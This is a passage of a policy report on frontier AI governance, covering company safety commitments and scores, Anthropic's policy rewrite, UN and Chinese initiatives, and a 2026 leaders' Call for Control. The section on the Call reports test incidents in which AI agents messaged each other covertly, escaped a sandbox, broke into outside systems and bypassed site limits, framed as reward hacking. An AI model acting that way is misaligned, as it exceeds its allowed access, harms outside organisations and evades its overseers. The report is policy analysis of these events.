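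A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish evidence except for the item on public reporting, and there are good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that make neither passed automatically. The questions also left room for interpretation, and the two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the answers.

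Still, the results fit what happened after Seoul. The six highest scorers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) all published a safety framework. Inflection, which had signed the White House text in the first round, scored 37% and published none. The ten companies that signed both texts averaged about 63% on the White House commitments, so a company's earlier conduct probably predicts whether it will keep a promise better than its signature does. The top six are also large or well-funded and have staff to write such documents, which may explain part of the pattern.

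Companies seem to have found promises about access to their models harder to keep than promises to publish. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to an April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The table puts the results for the Seoul signatories side by side. A dash means that the graders did not score the company.

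| Company | Safety framework (METR) | Score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade, 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | 80% |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | 83% |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- | 67% |
| Google | Yes | 20% | C | 77% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | Yes | 18% | – | 67% |
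| xAI | Yes, at first a draft | 16% | D | – |
| Nvidia | Yes | 16% | – | 50% |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | – | 43% |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | – | – | 53% |
| Samsung | For on-device AI only | – | – | – |
| Inflection | No | – | – | 37% |
| Mistral | No | – | F | – |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | No | – | D- | – |
| MiniMax, 01.AI, Technology Innovation Institute | No | – | – | – |

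### How Anthropic rewrote its rule

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, before any other company, and both recent graders ranked it first. A voluntary rule should therefore have been more likely to hold at Anthropic than anywhere else.

The version in force in 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set a weapons threshold that a model would cross if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would run a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. If staff could not show that the model was well short of the threshold, the company would treat it as having crossed it.

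Once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic needed safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. These requirements rested on a general promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The 2023 version said that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

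The rule did change what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the stricter safeguards for the first time, including classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) says it developed these increasingly accurate methods to comply with its own policy. The company had admitted to small lapses in the first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

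However, in the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it took effect.

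Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic dropped the general promise to hold back a model whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

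One reason Anthropic gave was that its tests had not produced clear answers. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more capable models were available by the time such studies ended. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the safeguards needed for later models might be beyond any one company. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

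The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds the argument that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. The company told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

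Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, which is when a pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Anthropic says only that in other circumstances it would "strongly consider" pausing.

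In return, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It must also publish a list of safety goals that it will grade itself against, though it says these are "not hard commitments".

Whether this broke the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. The promise in item IV not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model makes no exception for what competitors do, so on a plain reading Anthropic withdrew from its promise to stop. But the text also lets companies change their approaches if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic published several pages of them.

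### What the promises were worth

Critics conclude that companies keep these promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He reports that some observers now think such commitments from AI companies are worthless. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost", and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

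The record mostly supports the critics on the promise to halt. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had been tested, writing that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had "not yet arisen". Other companies had also tied their rules to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible, so a rival's equally dangerous model could release Meta from its own rule. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard can lower everyone's.

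The promises were still worth something. The safeguards that Anthropic introduced in 2025 took real work, and the company says it could implement them alone at reasonable cost. This fits the narrower conclusion that voluntary promises can lead a company to adopt safeguards like these but are unlikely to make it give up its place in a race. Anthropic gives much the same explanation.

Defenders can also point to the increase in published frameworks. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024), Alaga and colleagues counted only four companies with a framework. Six months later there were twelve. Some of the eight newcomers might have published anyway, but so many new frameworks around a shared deadline are good evidence that the commitments had an effect. Critics could also show that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks only because the earlier versions were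 public.

California, New York and the EU have since built legal requirements on the frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the framework it published, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The possibility of a fine makes it harder for companies to ignore their published promises, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to advise them to promise less.

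## United Nations resolutions and China's proposals

All 193 member states of the United Nations can vote in its General Assembly, so the Assembly's texts on AI can have wider support than any summit declaration. The Assembly adopted the main ones without a vote, which means no government objected strongly enough to ask for one. They are recommendations, mostly about human rights, sharing the benefits of AI, and setting up forums to study and discuss it. China has backed this approach, published its own proposals, and in July 2026 founded a separate organization in Shanghai. Neither the Assembly nor China has asked for the mandatory testing of frontier models that the Call for Control demands.

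### An American resolution and a Chinese one

The United States led resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The General Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. It also encouraged measures to evaluate and test systems for risks before deployment. Nearly every government has therefore accepted in principle that testing should come before release. But the Assembly did not specify who should do the testing, which dangers to look for, or what should happen to a system that fails.

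China led resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024 on capacity-building, or helping poorer countries get the computing power, skills and data to build and use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States supported it. Türkiye's Permanent Mission to the UN in Geneva lists co-sponsoring the resolution among the country's contributions to AI governance. Türkiye later joined the Call for Control, so a government can want both wider access to AI and stricter tests of it. The resolution also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which fits China's long-standing objection to American limits on chip exports.

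The United States and China could back each other's resolutions partly because neither country had to give anything up. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI and impose no obligations.

### The Global Digital Compact

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. In the Compact's section on AI, governments decided to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. They also called on standards bodies to work together on compatible AI standards, and asked for ideas on voluntary funding for capacity-building.

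The High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the United Nations appointed in 2023, had described the problem that the Compact was meant to address as a "global governance deficit". It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 belonged to none.

### What the panel and the dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly took another eleven months to agree on the rules for the two bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The rules are in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

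| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity, for three years | Governments and other interested groups |
| Task | Review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Output | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs if needed | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Meetings with governments | Presents its report at the Dialogue and updates the Assembly up to twice a year | Once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York |
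| Limits | "Non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell governments what to do | Cannot adopt rules |

Anyone qualified could apply to join the panel. The Secretary-General recommends 40 applicants, chosen for expertise and for a balance of regions and of men and women, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff are excluded, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Yoshua Bengio is one of the co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report on the Security Council's AI meeting of 23 September. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which should help keep the two reviews from contradicting each other but makes them less independent of each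 other than governments might think.

The panel's biggest weakness is its limited access to evidence. It can analyse existing research, but the Assembly gave it no right to test a model or see a company's internal results. Companies hold much of the best evidence on dangerous abilities, and the panel will get it only if they choose to share it. Funding is also limited because the UN Secretariat must support both bodies from its existing budget, and anything more depends on voluntary contributions.

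On the other hand, governments do not have to approve the panel's report. They do approve, line by line, the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual model for such bodies. That process commits governments to the findings but lets each of them try to soften the wording. Without this step, the AI panel can be blunter, but governments can more easily ignore its report.

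### What they produced in 2026

The panel used this freedom straight away. In June 2026 it warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether people misused it or it acted by itself, according to a timeline in *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by UNRIC, a UN information office. It also said AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". Governments had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, but in New Delhi, four months before the panel's warning, they left out any mention of risk. The panel has therefore brought severe risk back into a process that includes every state, though only as the opinion of 40 scientists.

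Member states formally launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, as IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* reports, and its first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The rules provided only for discussion and a summary, not a negotiated declaration. Some participants had hoped for more, and the Institute for Human Rights and Business had urged governments in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) to move beyond voluntary self-regulation.

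Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that campaigners and researchers at a gathering held alongside the session pressed for agreed red lines, meaning things AI should never be allowed to do, and for duties on developers to keep their systems controllable. They called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide. They also asked for safety work that "does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West". These demands combine the safety agenda of Bletchley with the development agenda of New Delhi, two agendas that governments have mostly pursued in separate texts.

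The next session, in New York in 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These understandings will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

### What the mandates leave out

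Military AI is the clearest omission, and governments tightened the exclusion as they negotiated. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution only mentioned that the Compact's own commitments were in the non-military domain. In the final text, the activities of the panel and the Dialogue are themselves "limited to the non-military domain".

This line is hard to draw for general-purpose models, because an army and a hospital can use the same one. The panel can presumably study whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen. It would have a much weaker case for studying how armed forces use that model to plan attacks, even though military competition is one of the main reasons to fear that governments will neglect safety.

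Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, in arms control talks in Geneva. In a 2026 article in the Chinese journal *Global AI Innovative Governance*, the scholar Xu Peixi treats those talks and the Compact as the "dual tracks" of the UN debate. The weapons talks are urgent. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, expressed "horror" at reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three people in Ukraine, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. But because the talks concern weapons, a frontier model that a defence ministry uses for analysis or cyberattacks can be left out of both tracks.

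The resolution on the panel and the Dialogue also contains nothing specific about the most capable models, and the words "frontier", "testing" and "verification" do not appear in it. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of seven subjects for the Dialogue, which also include human rights, open-source software and the gap between rich and poor countries.

### China's initiative and action plan

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China argued that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposed "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back, and the use of technological monopolies or unilateral sanctions to disrupt supply chains. It also said that companies that sell AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of their customers' countries.

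The initiative also covers safety, which Western accounts sometimes omit. China called for AI to remain under human control and for a testing and assessment system based on risk levels. It also supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI, nearly three years before the Call for Control asked for one.

China's Action Plan of July 2025 turned these principles into a 13-point programme. It covers computing infrastructure, data, energy use, cross-border open-source communities and help for developing countries. China proposed to assess risks, share information about threats and sort AI into safety categories, and it described the UN as the main channel for governance. The plan sets no capability threshold at which a developer would have to stop, and it does not cover how one country could check what happens in another's laboratories.

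### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At Shanghai's annual AI conference, Premier Li Qiang presented the plan and proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reported that Li warned of an AI "monopoly" and that the organization would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. The word "Launched" was premature, because the proposal did not win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

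A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Press reports name no member of the G7 or the European Union among the founders.

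WAICO is the only project in this group that rests on an agreement between states to create an organization, rather than on a declaration or resolution. The ministry described it as an independent intergovernmental body that aims to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The ministry announced no date for the agreement to take effect and no power for WAICO to test models or inspect companies. As of late 2026, WAICO therefore has members and a headquarters but no visible means of controlling frontier AI.

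WAICO is also awkward for China's argument that the UN should lead, because it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global points out. The ministry answers that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presents WAICO as a response to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. This claim has some merit, since the UN panel and Dialogue have no budget for training engineers or sharing computing power, and many of WAICO's founders need both.

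China has commercial reasons too. The conference that followed the signing produced 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion) in intended purchases, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Countries that train their engineers on Chinese open models are more likely to buy Chinese equipment and services later. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts China's approach, based on open-source models and development, with an American one based on export controls. Either approach could increase the influence of the country using it.

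### Access for states or duties for developers

The Chinese texts mostly address how states treat each other. They say a powerful country should not deny technology to a weaker one or tell it which systems to use. Mandatory testing concerns what developers must do before releasing a model, wherever they are based. A government could consistently support both. China already requires companies to register generative AI services with regulators before offering them to the public in China, although the checks focus on political and other prohibited content.

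The two approaches conflict more over enforcement. An international body that checks tests would need access to models, records or computing centres inside sovereign states, and a government that puts sovereignty first has good grounds to refuse. Testing before release also matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that finds a danger in a model on its own servers can switch it off, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Yet the Chinese texts promote open models much more specifically than they promote testing.

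This order of priorities is reasonable for a country with little computing power. The country gets a free model today, while catastrophic misuse is uncertain and may start elsewhere. Supporters of mandatory testing will struggle to win over such countries unless they also offer access.

### Can the UN govern frontier AI?

The best argument for the UN is legitimacy, since countries that will never build a frontier model have a seat in the Assembly but not in most smaller groups. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the UN as a leading force in AI governance and calls the choice of Guterres' successor critical. The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members, so the successor will nominate the next 40 if the panel continues after its review.

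The UN is one of the few places where American and Chinese officials discuss AI with other countries present, although the two governments have dealt with the most sensitive questions at bilateral summits.

But the process is slow. More than 21 months passed between the decision to hold a Dialogue and its first session, and developers released several generations of models in that time. Governments have yet to agree on which subjects should come first. The process is weaker still on verification, because a General Assembly resolution cannot give inspectors a right of entry, which would require a treaty or the consent of each state.

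US opposition may matter more than either problem. The Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the vote was 117 to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. But most of the leading developers are based in the United States, and the Assembly cannot make it regulate them.

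The UN seems well suited to gathering evidence that many governments will trust and to bargaining over access, but it is poorly suited to imposing tests on American companies while the US government objects. That could change if a serious incident led the US government to reconsider, because the panel and the Dialogue would already exist.

### Volker Türk's letter

Türk has asked for much more than the Assembly has. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the High Commissioner's office published a report in June 2026 arguing that states must regulate private companies throughout the AI supply chain, including developers. On 7 September Türk told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* reports that he wanted the countries that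 host AI development or supply it to agree on red lines. Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, reports that he also demanded independent checks.

A week later Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers, warning that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", as Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026) reported. Türk welcomed the companies' own proposals for safeguards but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), a reprint of the UN's news report, lists what the letter asks of the countries that host frontier companies:

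- make companies report serious incidents;
- verify what AI systems can do;
- require human rights due diligence, in which a company looks for ways its product could harm people's rights and acts to prevent them.

Türk also urged the United States and China to align their rules so that companies do not benefit from the laxer set. He wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, until research has made it safe. This request went further than anything in the Assembly's texts. Two weeks later, Brakel (2026) repeated it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*.

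The letter has no legal force, and Türk is politically vulnerable. The Nightly reports that both Moscow and Washington opposed the second term that Türk won in July 2026. But the argument relies on existing law. In a United Nations transcript, Türk describes human rights law as a binding framework for AI. The UN committee that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights holds that states must protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats from private parties. If a frontier model is such a threat, a government that leaves testing to the companies may already be violating the Covenant.

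But the two countries with the most frontier developers have accepted different parts of human rights law. Türk wrote that unchecked AI threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security. The United States has ratified the covenant that protects life, privacy and security, but not the one on economic and social rights, which covers food and health. China has ratified the second covenant but not the first.

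## The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI models

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. They and 20 other leaders asked companies to test models before release and let outsiders examine them. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international institution. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, did not sign. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

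### The run-up to the launch

Støre had hinted at the initiative the week before. In an interview carried by Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), he argued that the authorities would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The heads of three large American AI companies had just given similar warnings about their own industry. More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow down, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Støre was already in touch with other leaders about a political response.

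The comparison with arms makers is a good argument against letting AI companies judge their own safety. But a government can intervene against an arms company on its own territory, and none of the AI companies is Norwegian.

At the launch, Støre said that development of the most advanced models had to proceed at a pace that let people keep control of it. Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice, according to the Finnish president's press release. Despite Støre's remark about pace, the leaders did not ask anyone to slow down or pause. Testing might delay some releases, but that is much less than the AI workers had wanted.

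### The break-ins behind the warning

The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". They did not name a company, but the description closely matches incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. Eleven days before the launch, Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) linked these incidents to demands for new rules.

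OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment separated from the internet and the company's infrastructure. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had started in May to message each other through an internal store of software packages, which nobody had intended. In early July, agents compromised the store and caused an outage. They then used a second, previously unknown flaw in it to escape the sandbox and break into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. It discusses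 the behaviour under the heading of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by means its developers did not want.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, having reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers saw this as the first real case of loss of control, although the immediate damage was limited. That description is fair if loss of control includes a temporary lapse. Nobody at OpenAI directed the attack, but the company detected the behaviour and investigated it. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with a link to a separate investigation by METR.

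OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. The review began two days later and covered 141,006 test runs (Patel, 2026, *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal*). Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations (quoted in CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*). One model got into a live database, another published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026).

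Anthropic called this a failure of containment. Its models had internet access during tests that were supposed to be isolated, whereas OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape (Horne, 2026, *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*). The leaders' phrase about circumventing safeguards therefore fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's.

Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because companies run so many tests that rare events will happen, and Anthropic found these three only when it looked for them. In October, after the Call's launch, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also submitted real online forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. The company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude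 Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

### What the leaders asked of companies

The leaders want companies to "develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". "Develop" is a fairly strong verb because outsiders can see whether a company has published a protocol. "Mandatory" is harder to interpret because the request is addressed to companies. A law can make a test mandatory for every developer, but a company can make it mandatory only for its own staff, as some already do in their safety frameworks. None of the three demands asks a government to pass a law, though most readers will probably take "mandatory" as a demand for legislation.

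On outside evaluation, the leaders asked for more than companies had promised in Seoul, where the companies agreed only to explain what part outsiders play, if any. The Call would give "qualified evaluators" enough access to assess the risks, but the leaders did not settle how much access is enough, who decides that an evaluator is qualified, or who pays. The level of access matters because an evaluator who can only send questions to the finished product will learn less than one who can examine the model with its safeguards turned off, as OpenAI did in July.

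The Call also omits what should happen when a model fails testing. In Seoul, the companies had promised not to deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce an extreme risk. Under the Call, a company could still release a model after testing it, finding it dangerous and publishing the result.

The biggest gap is that a duty to test before deployment would not have prevented the incidents that the leaders cited as a reason to act. The break-ins happened during testing, and the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was an OpenAI research model for internal use only. If "deployment" means release to customers, the duty might never have applied to that model. Rules about how companies isolate their tests and supervise models they use internally would have been more relevant. The leaders could have covered both by defining deployment to include internal use, but they did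 not define it.

### What they asked of governments

Under the call, governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate common standards", strengthen transparency, share reports of serious safety incidents, and "ensure" that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Of the call's demands, these apply most directly to the signatories themselves, including the European Commission. The signatories could start on this work without waiting for the United States or China.

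The request for common standards is the least demanding item, because governments and standards bodies already work on them and "further develop" sets no end point. The leaders did not say whether the standards should cover the tests, the safeguards or the level of risk that makes a model unacceptable.

Shared incident reporting has the best evidence behind it. OpenAI's disclosure of an incident led Anthropic to look for its own, which helped to expose a problem there. But both companies made their disclosures to the public. Governments can share only the incidents they know about, and the Call contains no request that companies report to them, so they would depend on companies to come forward. The Call also does not define "serious". A narrow definition would exclude a sandbox escape that harms nobody, which may be the most useful kind of incident to report.

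"Ensure" is the strongest verb in the Call because it requires a result and not just an effort. The leaders used it for their most expensive promise, access to expertise for every region, but offered no money, deadline or body to deliver it. They also wrote that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. These passages address a common complaint in UN debates, that rich countries care about safety and neglect development. They may help explain why Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan could sign a text mainly about frontier models, although none of the three gave that reason.

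### What they asked of the United Nations' members

The leaders ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and to "explore" a new institution, meaning to discuss the idea. In the Finnish press release, Stubb went further and encouraged UN members to act to establish international bodies. This suggests that he wanted more than the 22 leaders could all accept, or at least felt freer to say so on his own.

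The phrase "enable verification" could mean that the institution's own inspectors would check compliance, or only that it would help governments do so. The leaders did not say who would set the capability thresholds at which states would meet, or what states would have to do then. They also did not propose a power to stop a model.

A widely read summary by NTB, Norway's national news agency, changed the meaning of this demand. It described an institution that would summon states that cross the agreed limits, which suggests something closer to a court for states. In the English text, models rather than states cross the thresholds, and the meeting is a consultation.

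### Who signed

The table groups by region the 22 signatories of the launch text published by the President of Finland. It also shows where the 20 companies that joined the Seoul commitments are based, as a rough test of which countries have a stake in frontier development.

| Region | Signatories at the launch | Companies in the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Norway, Finland (president and prime minister), Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia | None |
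| Rest of the European Union | Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain, European Commission | Mistral, in France, which did not sign at the launch |
| Other Europe and Central Asia | Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan | None |
| Middle East | Bahrain, United Arab Emirates | G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | None |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore | Five, in China and South Korea, which did not sign |
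| North America | Canada | Cohere, in Canada; eleven in the United States, which did not sign |

Seventeen of the 20 companies are therefore based in countries whose leaders were missing from the launch. The other three are in Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and none of them competes with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for the most capable model. Canada could still apply the Call to Cohere, a Canadian company whose safety framework came last in SaferAI's grading.

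The call has Nordic origins, but its signatories are varied. Half of the 20 countries, including Norway and Finland, had not signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Kazakhstan had helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization two months before the call, so joining a Chinese project did not stop a government from supporting mandatory testing. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed at the launch, and Canada and Germany were the only G7 members to do so. Sweden was the only Nordic state that did not sign then.

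The list stayed open to new signatories, and press counts soon differed. Stanciuc's count of 21 countries, given a day after the launch, may include a new signatory, or it may count the 21 national leaders on the original list, two of whom were from Finland. On 28 September, an article by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK referred to 22 leaders in one place and to Støre "and 22 others" in another. Austria and France were not on the launch list, and France was still absent on 23 September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

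### Who stayed out

The countries that did not sign included the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India and South Korea. Le Monde Informatique sensibly warns against assuming that a country that did not sign opposes the principle. None of these governments is known to have given a reason at the launch, and the French minister for AI had not commented two days later.

The proposed institution is the most likely explanation in the case of the United States, because the government had earlier objected at the UN to central control of AI by international bodies. The institution would have far less power than such control requires, but American officials could see it as a first step. The Call also asks for outsiders to have access to models, most of which belong to American companies.

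China's absence is harder to explain, because China had supported UN talks on an international AI institution since 2023. It may have objected to verification, which could bring foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. Or it may have seen little advantage in endorsing a European initiative while building its own organisation in Shanghai.

Britain and France broadly agreed with the signatories but may have stayed out because they wanted to lead such efforts themselves. In the week of the launch, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain wanted to broker a global AI agreement during its coming G20 presidency, and the Paris Call followed in November.

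### Praise, and a warning about liability

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the Call a week later. Mark Brakel, its policy director, said that heads of state had recognised "for the first time" that companies alone could not manage the risks. That overstates how new the idea was, because governments had already agreed at Bletchley to develop their own policies. But the Call's demands for mandatory testing and a new institution go well beyond what governments asked for at Bletchley.

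Brakel called the proposal for an institution, together with AI executives' recent offer to accept on-site inspectors, "excellent first steps", but warned above all that governments must not build a "liability shield", a legal protection that stops people who suffer harm from suing the developer. The leaders had not proposed one, and the Call does not mention liability. But when governments later turn requests into law, they will need the companies' cooperation, and a developer might accept compulsory tests in return for protection from lawsuits over models that pass. Tests of a fast-changing technology sometimes miss dangers. If that happened, the victims would bear the loss, and the company would have less reason to look for dangers that the tests do not cover.

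The institute also wanted governments to invest in hardware-based verification technology, so that a future agreement could include both China and the United States. This proposal is more practical than anything in the Call, because the signatories could fund the research without either country's permission.

### The sceptics' case and the signatories' answer

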